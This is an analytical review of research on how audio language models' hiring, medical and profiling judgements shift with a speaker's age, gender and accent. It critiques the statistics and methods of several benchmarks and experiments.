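Wu and colleagues conclude that commercial models are generally less biased than open ones. For interviews, this holds mainly for Gemini, whose bias scores for age and gender are about half those of the other models. GPT-4o Audio's age score is barely below GLM-4-Voice's, and Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, has the lowest accent score. Two models of each type are too few to support a general rule.

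The researchers also conclude that accent matters less than age or gender in these decisions. All four models fit that pattern, even though the researchers report only the highest score among the five accents, which should make accent's effect look larger. But the accents came from a different synthesiser than the age and gender voices, which may explain part of the difference. A fair ranking would need one synthesiser for all three traits.

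GUS doesn't show whether older candidates do worse. Suppose Qwen2.5-Omni accepts half of the interview answers in young voices. With a score of 0.200, it could accept anything from 30% to 70% of the same answers in elderly voices. At 30%, the adverse impact ratio would be 0.6, below the US warning threshold of 0.8. At 70%, the younger candidates would be worse off. Reporting how many answers the model accepted from each age group would have settled this.

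The experiment also lacked a same-group baseline, so some of the 0.2 may come from differences that any two recordings would have.

The recommendation results have more basic problems. To calculate them, Wu and colleagues list a model's top ten suggestions for each group, measure how well the rankings agree for each pair of groups, and report the difference between the most and least similar pairs. The text reports differences of 0.63 to 0.72 for GPT-4o Audio and 0.46 to 0.52 for Gemini, but the table reverses the two models. The reported differences are also larger than the formula allows. Two identical lists of ten would score 45/110, or 0.41, so no difference could exceed that, yet the averages in the table run from 0.47 to 0.71. The decision scores use a different measure, so these errors don't affect them directly, but the errors are a reason to treat all the results with some caution.

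### Arguing with a rejection

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model would reverse a decision under pressure. Using scripts that the models had rejected in every voice, they told the model it was wrong and urged the alternative for up to four more turns. The table shows how often each of the two open models reversed its decision.

| Model | Young men | Young women | Elderly men |
|---|---|---|---|
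| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71% | 69% | 88% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 91% | 84% | 95% |

Only one FairDialogue result shows the direction of a bias, and it favours older male voices. The reversals took about the same number of turns for every group, averaging between 2.25 and 2.73. Wu and colleagues don't report how many conversations each percentage is based on. The 17-point difference between young and elderly men in Qwen2.5-Omni would be convincing with 100 conversations per group, but not with 20.

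They interpret the results as evidence that biased decisions may persist over a conversation. However, the experiment began with the same decisions for every voice, so it measured how easily each model changes its decision. That could matter if a recruiter questions the software's rejections and gets more of them reversed for some voices than for others. The table has no column for elderly women, so it doesn't cover Marijke's case.

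### The Princeton promotion tests

He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to decide whether to promote a construction worker to senior construction worker, based on a clip "from an interview". All the voices spoke the same sentence. GPT-4o promoted 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female voices, an adverse impact ratio of 0.54.

Chance could produce a gap like this fairly easily. If the 21 promotions were distributed at random among the 43 voices, the result would be at least this uneven about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.07), just above the usual 5% threshold. If GPT-4o's true promotion rates are close to the observed ones, a new test would need about 40 voices of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

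For a job in makeup sales, which people stereotypically associate with women, GPT-4o again favoured men, promoting 45% of the male voices and 26% of the female ones. The ratio of female to male promotion rates is 0.58, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. If stereotypes about the job had caused the construction result, women should have done better in this test. A general preference for male voices could explain both results, but so could some peculiarity of the 43 voices used in both tests, which makes the makeup test weaker confirmation of a general preference.

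Other variations showed little or no bias. When the speaker said "I am a talented and skilled person" and GPT-4o had to recommend a job as a carpenter or a housekeeper, it chose carpenter for 75% of the men and 69.6% of the women, a difference of about one voice. In another test, the speaker introduced a student presentation and GPT-4o judged whether they sounded confident. The prompt told it to consider tone, speed and other vocal traits, but it answered "Confident" for all 43 voices, so the test could not reveal much about bias.

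In a hiring test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o was prompted to offer female software engineers a salary of at least 50,000 and male ones at least 80,000. The offers matched the gender of the voice for 42 of the 43 voices (97.7%). This shows that GPT-4o could hear gender and act on it when told to, but not what it would have offered without the instruction.

These clips were all only a sentence or two long and contained almost no information about the speaker's ability, so GPT-4o had little besides the voice to distinguish the candidates. A real interview answer gives a model more information, so the voice may affect the decision less. FairDialogue's longer scripts are somewhat closer to an interview, and decisions still changed with the voice, but even those scripts lasted only about ten seconds.

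### Tests on more models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and later experiments have tested more systems. Their results depend heavily on the question.

Lin and colleagues told 12 models to act as a senior human resources manager and write a short assessment of a candidate's competence, manner, cultural fit and appropriate pay. To test for gender bias, they used recordings of 91 actors. Their bias score is the percentage of ratings that would have to change for men and women to receive the same mix of ratings. The average score was 1.9 for candidate assessments and 14.0 when the same models suggested hobbies. Five of the 12 models showed a statistically significant gender difference in the assessments. DeSTA2.5-Audio had the highest score, 7.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 1.2, which was not significant.

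The low average is only partly encouraging, because most of the models gave nearly everyone middling ratings. The "interview responses" were neutral sentences that the actors had recorded for research on emotion, so the models had no work experience to assess. An employer that asks for a cautious written summary may get one that hardly depends on the voice but is also of little use for choosing between candidates.

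Holtermann and colleagues required eight models to choose which of two terms better described a speaker, for example "lawyer" or "legal assistant", which left less room for vague answers. There were 12 such pairs of jobs, each with one stereotypically male term and one stereotypically female term. The 1,370 recordings were of everyday speech, matched so that a man and a woman of similar age and accent said the same words.

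Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest bias, with a log odds ratio of 0.63, which means the odds of it choosing the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female voice. If it chose that job for 50% of the women, it would choose it for about 65% of the men. Three of the eight models (LLaMA-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2) showed no significant bias.

Choosing a label for a stranger is more like suggesting a suitable vacancy to a candidate, as a recruiting tool does, than hiring someone. A small bias in those suggestions could send men and women towards different jobs before anyone decides whether to hire them.

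When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a man's and a woman's recording together and asked for a short profile of each speaker, it described the men far more often as "authoritative" and "analytical", and the women as "engaging" and "collaborative". All four words are compliments, so a recruiter might not notice anything wrong with a summary that used them. Their effect would depend on the job, and "engaging" might even help in Marijke's.

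*AudioTrust* looks like the most relevant test, because one of its tasks is to choose between two applicants for a customer service job from recordings of the same self-introduction. It covered 14 models and varied age as well as gender and accent. However, the example prompt tells the model to "use gender as the evaluation criterion", so a preference for one gender may only mean that the model followed the instruction.

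The benchmark's findings on age are also contradictory. Its summary lists older-sounding voices among the disadvantaged groups, but in its detailed results the models tended to favour older speakers. The scores can't resolve this, because the published formula should give values between 0 and 2 and many of those in the tables are negative. *AudioTrust* is therefore poor evidence of age bias in either direction.

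### Age in the voice

None of the hiring tests shows clearly whether audio models favour younger or older candidates. The most carefully controlled test that does show which way vocal age shifts a model's decisions concerns medicine. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, gave six models 170 patient descriptions in voices cloned from 12 speakers and asked whether each patient needed surgery. Six speakers were in their twenties and six were 60 or over, and half of the 12 were women. The models answered either directly or after reasoning about the likely illness. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model recommended surgery.

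| Model | Young, direct | Older, direct | Young, with reasoning | Older, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 85.3 | 73.5 | 23.7 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87.6 | 90.1 | 22.6 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 |

Four of the six models gave significantly different advice to young and older voices when they answered directly, and five did when they reasoned first. The average gap was about 4 points in both conditions. With reasoning, all but one of the models recommended surgery less often for older voices than for young ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended it only about half as often. Reasoning removed the significant differences between male and female voices, but asking a model to reason before it scores an interview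 may not remove age bias.

Part of the age gap may come from the quality of the clips. The older voices took longer to read the same text than the younger ones (42 seconds on average, against 34), and a speech recogniser made more errors on them (8.9% of words, against 6.1%). The models were very sensitive to small errors. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B recommended surgery for 97.6% of cases when it read the original text, but for only 14.8% when it read automatic transcripts of the clips. A few more unclear words in the older clips could explain some of its 12-point age gap.

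The statistical tests probably also overstate the certainty of the results, since they compare many clips from only six speakers per age group. And the researchers used only speakers who clearly sounded their age. When they checked 200 speakers, listeners' impressions of age disagreed with the stated age for 18%. The effect on a typical 62-year-old might therefore be smaller.

The direction of the effect may not carry over to hiring. Surgery is riskier for older patients, so a model that recommends it less often for older voices may be crudely applying a sensible medical rule. That justification doesn't apply to job interviews. The experiment does suggest, however, that a model can treat the age of a voice as information about a case even when nobody has asked it to consider the voice.

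A newer study, *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models, including Qwen3-Omni, for age stereotypes using synthetic voices of younger and elderly men. After hearing a speaker, each model chose between continuations that fitted a stereotype about the speaker's group and ones that contradicted it. An unbiased model should choose each kind half the time.

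The models made stereotypical choices 4 points more often on average when they heard an elderly voice than when they read a transcript, and 3.2 points less often when they heard a young voice. The share for elderly voices rose in seven of the eight models. The effect is small but fairly consistent, and about twice as large as the one for gender. The test covered stereotypes in general, so the 4-point shift cannot be converted into a number of lost job offers.

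The models differed widely in how well they identified age from the voice. Audio Flamingo 3 identified none of the elderly speakers as elderly, and Voxtral identified 13.4%. Qwen3-Omni identified 88.1%, but chose the stereotypical continuation for only 53.1% of the elderly voices, so it apparently detected age but made little use of it.

When the researchers also stated the speaker's age group in writing, Qwen3-Omni's share of stereotypical choices for elderly speakers rose from 53.1% to 85.3%, and Voxtral's from 48.8% to 75.7%. Voxtral had probably seemed balanced partly because it could hardly detect age from the voice. Difficulty detecting age doesn't explain Audio Flamingo 3's low bias, because its share was only 54.2% even with the written label. Across the eight models, the label raised the share by an average of 20 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9 for young ones, although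 the prompt never told the models to use it.

This matters for hiring because applicants rarely submit only a recording. If the software also gives the model Marijke's CV, her graduation year could have a larger effect than anything in her voice. An audit that used only the recordings would miss this effect. However, Ambilduke and colleagues stated age directly, and a graduation year only implies it, so its effect may be weaker.

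A speaker's words can also influence a model more than their voice does. *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* describes tests of real-time voice systems, including GPT Realtime 2, that only partly recognised speakers' ages and accents. Most of the systems guessed that a child was speaking when given a child's script read in an older adult's voice. With systems like these, Marijke would probably reveal her age more clearly by mentioning her "thirty years in hotels" than by speaking slowly, and a transcript-based system would receive those words too.

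Neither of the two experiments on how audio models respond to older voices shows whether sounding old disadvantages women more than men. Ambilduke and colleagues used only male voices to test age, and Tam and Chen reported age and gender separately.

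## Accent and the scores audio language models give to identical answers

Accent mattered less than age or gender in FairDialogue, the test of yes-or-no hiring decisions. Its accent scores for interviews ranged from 0.06 to 0.16. In a University of Washington study, Ahia, Tsvetkov and colleagues instead had audio language models score recordings from one to seven. The models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British voices clearly higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian voices speaking the same script.

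### Delivery and content

The team presented the study, *The Cost of Sounding Different*, in October 2026 at EMNLP, a language technology conference. It covers four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT-Audio 1.5 from OpenAI, and Qwen 3 Omni from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers used male and female synthetic voices in five accents (American, British, Chinese, Indian and Nigerian). The models scored each recording separately for delivery and content.

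A gap in the delivery scores is hard to interpret. The model may be scoring how easy the speaker is to follow, which matters for a job like Marijke's, or it may be penalising speakers for sounding foreign. An awkward synthetic voice could also lower the score, and a synthesiser trained mostly on American English is more likely to sound awkward in other accents.

None of this justifies the lower content scores the models gave to some accents, because the words were identical. The models also transcribed the speech accurately, so mishearing is an unlikely cause. An employer that ignored the delivery score to be fair to foreign speakers would therefore still pass on part of the penalty. Human employers made a similar mistake in the experiment by Taveras and colleagues, lowering their estimates of a worker's mathematics score when they heard the worker's accent.

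The practical effect of such a gap depends on the employer's cut-off. Suppose a model scores every answer 5 or 6, and gives a 6 to 50% of the answers in one accent but to only 20% of the same answers in another. The averages are 5.5 and 5.2, a small difference on a seven-point scale. If the employer invites everyone with at least a 5, it invites all the candidates in both groups. If it requires a 6, it invites 50% of one group and 20% of the other, an adverse impact ratio of 0.4.

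Google and OpenAI, which make three of the four models, helped fund the research, so any sponsor influence would more likely have softened these findings than exaggerated them.

### Larger gaps with real speakers

The Washington team checked its results with scripted and unscripted recordings of 52 people. The gaps were larger than with the synthetic voices.

One likely reason is that synthetic voices weaken accents, as cloning seems to have done in Yang and colleagues' Mandarin experiment. Cloning closed at least half of the intelligibility gap between accented and standard speakers, measured on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, with no reliable differences among the three cloning systems. The experiment suggests only the direction of the effect, because regional accents in Mandarin differ from foreign accents in English and the Washington voices may not have been clones.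 FairDialogue's synthetic voices may also weaken accents.

Differences in fluency, nervousness and microphones among the human speakers could also have widened the gaps, even if the models reacted no more strongly to accent than they did in the synthetic recordings. If the 52 people were spread evenly over the five accents, each group had about ten, and one person who scored two points below the others would lower the group's average by 0.2. In the unscripted recordings the words differed too, so some answers may have deserved a lower content score. The scripted recordings are therefore better evidence about accent, although the unscripted ones are closer to what an interview tool receives.

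### What VIBE measures

Lin and colleagues used only real speakers in VIBE, and many more of them. They gave 12 models five tasks, each in response to a recording: suggest three hobbies for the speaker, write a short story about an imaginary person, profile the speaker as a customer in a luxury shop, write a casting director's memo about the speaker, and review the speaker as a job candidate.

The models answered in free text, which is hard to compare across hundreds of speakers, so the researchers had a text-only language model, Qwen3-8B, turn each answer into a few labels. A candidate review, for example, became four labels, including one for competence. A person checked 2,280 of the labels against the original answers and agreed with 97.2% of them.

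The bias score compares how often each label occurs for each accent. For competence, the calculation begins with the share of speakers in each accent group whom the model rated low, medium or high. Averaging these shares over the groups gives a reference mix. Each group's distance from the reference is the share of its labels that would have to change to match it. The researchers average the distances and rescale them so that 0 means identical mixes and 100 means that no two groups share a single label. With *G* groups, the calculation simplifies to

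$$\mathrm{nTVD} = \frac{100}{G-1} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \left| P_g(v) - \bar{P}(v) \right|$$

where *P<sub>g</sub>*(*v*) is the share of group *g* that received label *v*, and *P̄*(*v*) is the average of that share over all groups. The abbreviation stands for normalised total variation distance. The score for a task is the average over its labels.

The highest score in the study, 46, came from comparing the hobbies DeSTA2.5-Audio suggested to women and men. It tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. At that score, 54% of the labels still coincided, so Lin and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that the two distributions barely overlap.

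### Small effects in candidate reviews

Lin and colleagues ran the accent test on two collections of recordings. The main one has 406 people whose first language is Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean or Russian, each reading one English paragraph. The second has 24 people, four for each of six first languages (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese), but each reads the same 400 sentences. The table gives the average score over the 12 models and how many of them had a statistically significant accent difference.

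| Task | Average score, 406 speakers | Models with a significant difference | Average score, 24 speakers | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.29 | 6 | 8.25 | 7 |
| Profiling a shopper | 11.72 | 3 | 6.28 | 8 |
| Writing a story | 9.94 | 6 | 6.02 | 7 |
| Casting an actor | 8.25 | 3 | 4.63 | 9 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 2.31 | 1 | 1.97 | 7 |

Accent affected candidate reviews least in both collections, at most about a quarter as much as it affected hobbies. In the main collection, only DeSTA2.5-Audio showed a significant difference in candidate reviews, where it scored 9.47.

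Average scores are lower in the second collection, yet more of the differences are significant. The larger amount of speech in the second collection explains much of this. The main collection has one recording per person, or about 68 answers per accent. If a model rated answers "high" or "medium" at random with equal probability, chance differences between groups of that size would produce a score of about 5. The second collection has 1,600 recordings per accent, so chance would produce a score of only about 1, or somewhat more because recordings of the same person resemble each other. A small but real effect of accent on candidate reviews would easily be missed in the main collection and detected in the second.

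Seven of the 12 models reviewed candidates differently by accent, though only slightly on average. The models ranked similarly by accent bias in the two collections (correlation 0.76), which suggests that the scores reflect something stable about the models.

As in the gender test, the scores are small partly because nearly everyone received a middling review. Four models scored exactly 0.00 on candidate reviews in the main collection. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had the highest accent score of any model on hobbies in that collection, 22.46, so it could evidently detect differences between the speakers and used them when the question allowed it. The speakers read a request to fetch some groceries, which contained nothing on which to judge a candidate.

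The score can also hide a large difference in one rating. Suppose a model rates 60% of the speakers highly competent in five of the accents and 30% in the sixth, and rates everyone else medium. The score for competence is 10. If the other three ratings don't vary with accent, the score for the whole review is 2.5, close to the average in the table. But an employer that invited only speakers rated highly competent would invite those with the sixth accent at half the rate of the others.

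The measure can also miss differences in rare labels, because the researchers dropped any label that occurred fewer than ten times in a collection to keep stray wording from inflating the scores. A model could therefore have rated nine speakers with the same accent "low" and everyone else in the main collection "medium", and still have scored zero. Nine people are about 13% of an average accent group. Lin and colleagues tried six thresholds from 1 to 40 and found that stricter ones lowered the scores but, except at the extremes, hardly changed the ranking of the models. This supports comparisons between models, but the absolute scores remain uncertain.

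### Yes-or-no decisions and graded scores

The results of Wu and colleagues in FairDialogue differ from the Washington team's partly because the models had to give different kinds of answers. Accent can shift the graded score of any answer, but it changes a yes-or-no decision only when it pushes an answer across the line between acceptance and rejection.

Suppose a model scores answers on an underlying scale that follows a bell curve and accepts the better half. An accent that lowers every score by 0.2 standard deviations would change about 8% of the decisions, which matches GPT-4o Audio's accent score of 0.080 in FairDialogue. GLM-4-Voice had the highest accent score, 0.158, which corresponds to a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, not far below the 0.47 that human listeners deducted in the accent experiments. If the model accepts 90% of the answers in the favoured accent, fewer of them are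 near the cutoff, and a shift of about 0.37 is needed to change 8% of the decisions.

These conversions are rough. Some of FairDialogue's changed decisions probably came from ordinary differences between recordings, and some may have favoured the accented voice, so the real penalties could be much smaller. But FairDialogue's low numbers are consistent with an accent penalty that would be obvious on a seven-point scale.

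Graded scores also make an accent penalty easier to detect than yes-or-no decisions do. If each accent has its own separate set of recordings, a researcher needs about 400 recordings per accent with graded scores, or about 600 with yes-or-no decisions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. Using the same answers in both accents reduces both numbers. Graded scores lose their advantage when a model uses only one or two points of the scale, as most of VIBE's models did in the candidate reviews.

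### Which accents each study compared

VIBE had no native speakers in either of its accent collections. It can show that a model treats Korean speakers differently from Spanish ones, but a model that deducted the same amount from every foreign accent would score zero for accent bias. The Washington study included American and British voices and compared standard accents with non-standard ones, as most experiments on human listeners did. This may be the most important difference between the two studies, because VIBE cannot make the comparison in which the Washington study found its gaps.

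FairDialogue included native accents but no Chinese accent, one of the two that did badly in the Washington study. Its "African" label covers a continent of very different accents, whereas the Washington team specified a Nigerian accent.

FairDialogue's formula also shrinks some gaps, because it averages each accent's differences from all the others. Suppose a model accepts 50% of the answers in each of the three native accents and 30% in the Indian and African accents, rejecting the same answers in both. The African accent differs by 20 points from each native accent and not at all from the Indian one, so its score is 0.15. A direct comparison of the American and African accents would give 0.20.

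Unlike the measures in FairDialogue and VIBE, the average scores the Washington team compared show which accent did worse. They indicate that a Nigerian accent is likely to count against a candidate.

### Different voices and models

Differences in the strength of the synthetic accents may also help explain why one study found large gaps and the other small ones. Both FairDialogue and the main Washington experiment used synthetic voices, but two synthesisers can produce very different versions of an Indian accent, and the milder version will tend to cause a smaller penalty. The Washington team found larger gaps with human speakers, which fits this explanation.

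The two studies shared three model families but no models. FairDialogue tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, while the Washington team tested the larger Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-Audio 1.5 and Qwen 3 Omni. If newer or larger models pick up more detail from a voice, they may also react more to accent. Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the smaller models, had the lowest accent score in FairDialogue's interviews, and its two versions had the lowest average bias in VIBE.

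*AudioTrust* gives some evidence that more capable models are more biased. In its hiring and other decision tests, the models with the highest unfairness scores were OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio and GPT-4o mini Audio and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several weaker open models, such as Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, scored lower. Wu and colleagues concluded the opposite from FairDialogue, where the commercial models were less biased on average.

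*AudioTrust* also found an overall preference for American accents, as did the Washington study. But if its accent prompt names the criterion, as its gender prompt does, a capable model might score as more biased because it follows the instruction better. VIBE doesn't fit the idea neatly either. Its most accent-biased model was DeSTA2.5-Audio, a fairly small open model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranked near the top or the bottom depending on the task.

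Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by playing the same recordings of native and foreign speakers to the same models twice, asking first for a decision and then for a seven-point score. If the accent gap appeared only in the scores, the type of question would explain FairDialogue's small effects. If it appeared in both, those effects would more likely come from FairDialogue's voices, accents or models.

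The Washington study is most relevant to employers whose tools rank candidates by score. A tool that only rejects the weakest few answers is closer to FairDialogue's yes-or-no decisions, and an accent penalty would change fewer of its results. Neither study included a Dutch accent, nor did VIBE. Human listeners have marked down Dutch-accented candidates in some experiments, but the models' lower scores for Chinese and Nigerian voices don't show how they would score Marijke's. A hotel chain that recruits in Utrecht would need to test its software with Dutch speakers, preferably real people rather than synthetic voices.

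## Why an audio language model's judgement changes with the voice

An audio language model can give the same answer a lower score when it is spoken in a different voice, for at least five reasons. The table lists each reason and the result that would point to it.

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Mishearing | The model transcribes the low-scoring voices less accurately |
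| Stereotypes about a group | The voice raises some ratings and lowers others, depending on the job or trait |
| Learned norms of professional speech | Scores fall steadily as a voice departs from the norm, whatever the speaker's group |
| Quirks of individual voices | The gap disappears when each group has many speakers |
| Artefacts of synthetic or processed speech | Processing a recording changes the scores even when listeners hear no difference |

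### Mishearing and distance from American speech

Mishearing is the easiest cause to check, because an experimenter can ask the model to transcribe the speech. When the University of Washington team did this in its accent experiment, the models accurately transcribed some speakers they described as hard to understand. The models' comments on intelligibility were therefore a poor guide to how much they had recognised.

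The models may have been estimating how well a human listener would understand the speaker, or may just have learned that people often call foreign speakers hard to understand.

A model that transcribes the recordings well may still mishear them when judging candidates, because it may recognise words better when transcribing is its only task. A stricter test would give the model a correct transcript along with each recording, to find out whether the gap remains.

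The Washington team also measured each voice's acoustic distance from American speech, which can help to separate a learned pronunciation norm from a stereotype about a group. If a model treats American pronunciation as the professional standard, its scores should fall steadily with distance, and a Dutch and a Nigerian speaker at the same distance should lose the same number of points. If the model reacts to the group instead, one of them could lose more. British voices differ from American ones in many vowels but still scored clearly above the Chinese and Nigerian voices. Distance alone could explain that only if the British voices were acoustically closer to the American ones than the Chinese and Nigerian voices were.

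The source of such a norm is less clear. Older scoring models learned from human raters' marks, but the audio language models in these tests had no interview ratings to learn from. They presumably picked up any norm from their general training, in which American English is likely to be common.

### Stereotypes linked to gender

A stereotype should push a speaker towards some jobs and away from others, whereas a general bias against a voice should lower every rating. Holtermann and colleagues tested eight models for this kind of pattern, using 1,370 clips, of which 970 were recordings of real people. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest bias, both with jobs and when choosing between paired adjectives such as "logical" and "emotional". Its odds of picking the stereotypically male adjective were about 1.4 times as high for men's voices as for women's.

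The researchers then gave the models the same words as text instead of speech, with a common American man's or woman's name in front to signal gender. The table shows the odds ratio for jobs in four of the models, where 1 means no stereotyping.

| Model | Recorded voice | Written words with a name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.88 | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.45 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.37 | 1.06 |
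| GPT-4o Audio | 1.09 | 1.49 |

Three of the four models stereotyped more when they received the voice, and Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice input amplifies bias. Part of the difference may arise because a voice is a stronger sign of gender than a first name.

GPT-4o Audio showed the opposite pattern. It consistently declined to state a speaker's gender, which the researchers attribute to a safeguard, although the Princeton salary test indicates that GPT-4o can detect gender. OpenAI's safeguards may have weakened the influence of the voice but left the stereotypes attached to written names intact.

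Among the other seven models, those that identified gender correctly more than 80% of the time were also more biased. This fits the stereotype explanation, because a model can't apply a stereotype about a group it doesn't recognise. But seven models are few, and the more biased ones were generally larger and more capable, so another difference between the models could explain the bias. Recognising a group also isn't enough to produce bias. In the age-stereotype test, Qwen3-Omni recognised most of the elderly speakers but made little use of that information.

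### Altering the voice

To test whether pitch drives the effect, Holtermann and colleagues also sorted the recordings into eight equal groups by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the stereotypically female job for 49.9% of recordings in the lowest-pitched group and 68.2% in the highest. The lowest voices were presumably almost all men's and the highest almost all women's, so this comparison adds little to the gender result.

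The researchers then lowered the pitch of the highest-pitched group of recordings in stages, from a median of 219 hertz towards the 99 hertz of the lowest group, and repeated the adjective test. The share of stereotypically female adjectives fell fairly steadily in every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro originally chose them for 61.2% of the high voices and 46.7% of the low ones. At the stage where the two groups matched best, it chose them for 47.1% and 46.6%.

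The researchers chose that stage because it matched, so the near-equality is partly a result of their choice. The gradual fall is better evidence that changing the sound changes the judgement. It may not isolate the effect of pitch, however, because simple pitch-shifting can also move the resonances of the mouth and throat, which are another strong sign of a speaker's sex.

The software also had side effects. Even shifts too small for a listener to notice changed the models' choices, so the researchers applied such shifts to the voices they had otherwise left unaltered, to make the comparison fair. After this processing, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose stereotypically female adjectives for 34.2% of the lowest voices, up from 25.2% in the original recordings. That 9-point rise is larger than the original difference between the lowest and highest voices, which was about 8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure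 barely changed.

Tests that use a different synthesiser for each accent, or compare cloned voices with untouched recordings, have a serious problem, because the model could be reacting to traces of the software that no human listener would notice.

Quirks of individual voices are a less convincing explanation when several models respond differently to the same clips. In the advice experiment by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, the gap in helpfulness between the best- and worst-treated accents was 0.59 points on the five-point scale for LFM2-Audio and 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. A flaw in the Eastern European clones could explain why those speakers got the worst advice from LFM2-Audio, but not why that model's gap was about four times as large.

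Lin and colleagues likewise found that DeSTA2.5-Audio was the most accent-biased model in both of their collections, although the speakers and sentences differed.

### How the model is built

*VoiceBBQ* compared two models that process sound differently. The benchmark consists of short stories about people from different social groups, each followed by a question that invites a stereotyped answer. Synthetic voices read the stories aloud, and the models received the questions as text. The 16 voices included four for each combination of male or female and American or British.

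Researchers expected the voice to affect LLaMA-Omni's judgement less than Qwen2-Audio's. Both models started with the sound encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper, which turns a recording into numbers for the language model. LLaMA-Omni's developers kept the encoder unchanged during training, while Qwen2-Audio's developers trained it together with the rest of the model, which could have taught it to pass on more of the speaker's characteristics.

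The result was the reverse. In stories that contained enough information to answer the question, changing the speaker's gender moved LLaMA-Omni's bias score by more than 3 percentage points in four of the 11 categories, but moved Qwen2-Audio's by that much in only one. LLaMA-Omni's largest change was 7.3 points. The researchers then suggested that an unchanged encoder passes on the speaker's characteristics mostly intact, while joint training teaches the encoder to discard them.

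This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their underlying language models and training data, so the experiment can't show that the encoder caused the difference. Some of the published significance tests also look wrong. A test statistic of 248 isn't marked as significant but one of 88 is, which shouldn't happen with the test the researchers name.

Holtermann and colleagues found almost the opposite. Qwen2-Audio was one of the more biased models they tested, while LLaMA-Omni2, the successor to the model in *VoiceBBQ*, showed no significant bias. This may be because LLaMA-Omni2 often failed to detect the speaker's gender, which it identified correctly only 36% of the time.

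The two tests also use the voice differently. In *VoiceBBQ*, it belongs to a narrator who has nothing to do with the question, whereas Holtermann and colleagues asked the models to describe the speaker. Qwen2-Audio may well ignore a narrator's voice but still use the same voice when asked to judge the speaker. Job interviews resemble the second case, so a low bias score on *VoiceBBQ* would give an employer little reassurance.

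### Models that neglect delivery

Some voice systems barely use how a person says something, which seems to contradict the evidence of voice bias. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial systems that hold live conversations, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. When the systems played a bank officer checking a transfer of $8,400, and the caller authorised it in a frightened voice, they approved it in 19 of 20 calls. When they played an emergency dispatcher phoning back a caller who was crying but insisted that everything was fine, they ended all 20 calls as routine.

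Three of the four systems could detect these emotions but didn't act on them. When the researchers played the opening clips and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, these three answered yes far more often for the emotional versions than for the neutral ones.

Explicit instructions helped in one scenario. When told not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the caller's tone suggested pressure, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 frightened calls. Given a similar instruction, they kept the line open for only one of the 20 crying callers.

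The systems were also poor at naming a speaker's accent when the text suggested a different country. Five speakers with different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT Realtime 2 named each speaker's accent correctly at most once in 15 attempts, and mostly named the country in the passage instead. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus recognised the Indian accent in 13 of 15 attempts but never recognised the Mandarin accent. The test used only one voice per accent, and its passages were full of national clichés, which made it unusually hard.

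Part of the explanation is that these models represent features of the voice internally, including some they can't report when asked. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from the numbers at one stage, or "layer", of a model's processing. In an early layer of Gemma-4 12B, an open model from Google, a probe could tell which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time. The model itself, when asked the same question, was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Probes could also identify gender, accent and emotion more easily in early layers than in later ones.

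The probes had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on the right answers and gave them the start and end of each stretch. But extra training of the layers where the information faded raised Gemma's accuracy from 35.4% to 66.2% on questions about patterns within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed. Accuracy on questions about the words hardly changed. Evidently the model already contained much of the information about delivery but wasn't using it.

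Peng and colleagues also compared models' accuracy when given an original recording and when given a synthetic voice reading the same words. For 19 open models, the original recording raised accuracy by an average of 9.8 percentage points on questions about the recording as a whole, such as who is speaking or with what emotion, but by only 3.1 points on questions about patterns within it, such as stress and intonation. In an interview, stress and intonation should matter more, because they help convey what a candidate means, whereas the speaker's identity should be irrelevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much more on both kinds of question, 27.7 and 26.4 points respectively, so a more capable model will not necessarily be less sensitive to who is speaking.

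The effect of a voice also depends on how clearly the words settle the decision. Suppose a voice halves the odds of a favourable decision. If a caller clearly authorises a transfer, the chance of approval might fall from 99% to 98%, a change that five test calls would almost never reveal. For a middling interview answer, the chance of acceptance might fall from 50% to 33%, which would change many outcomes.

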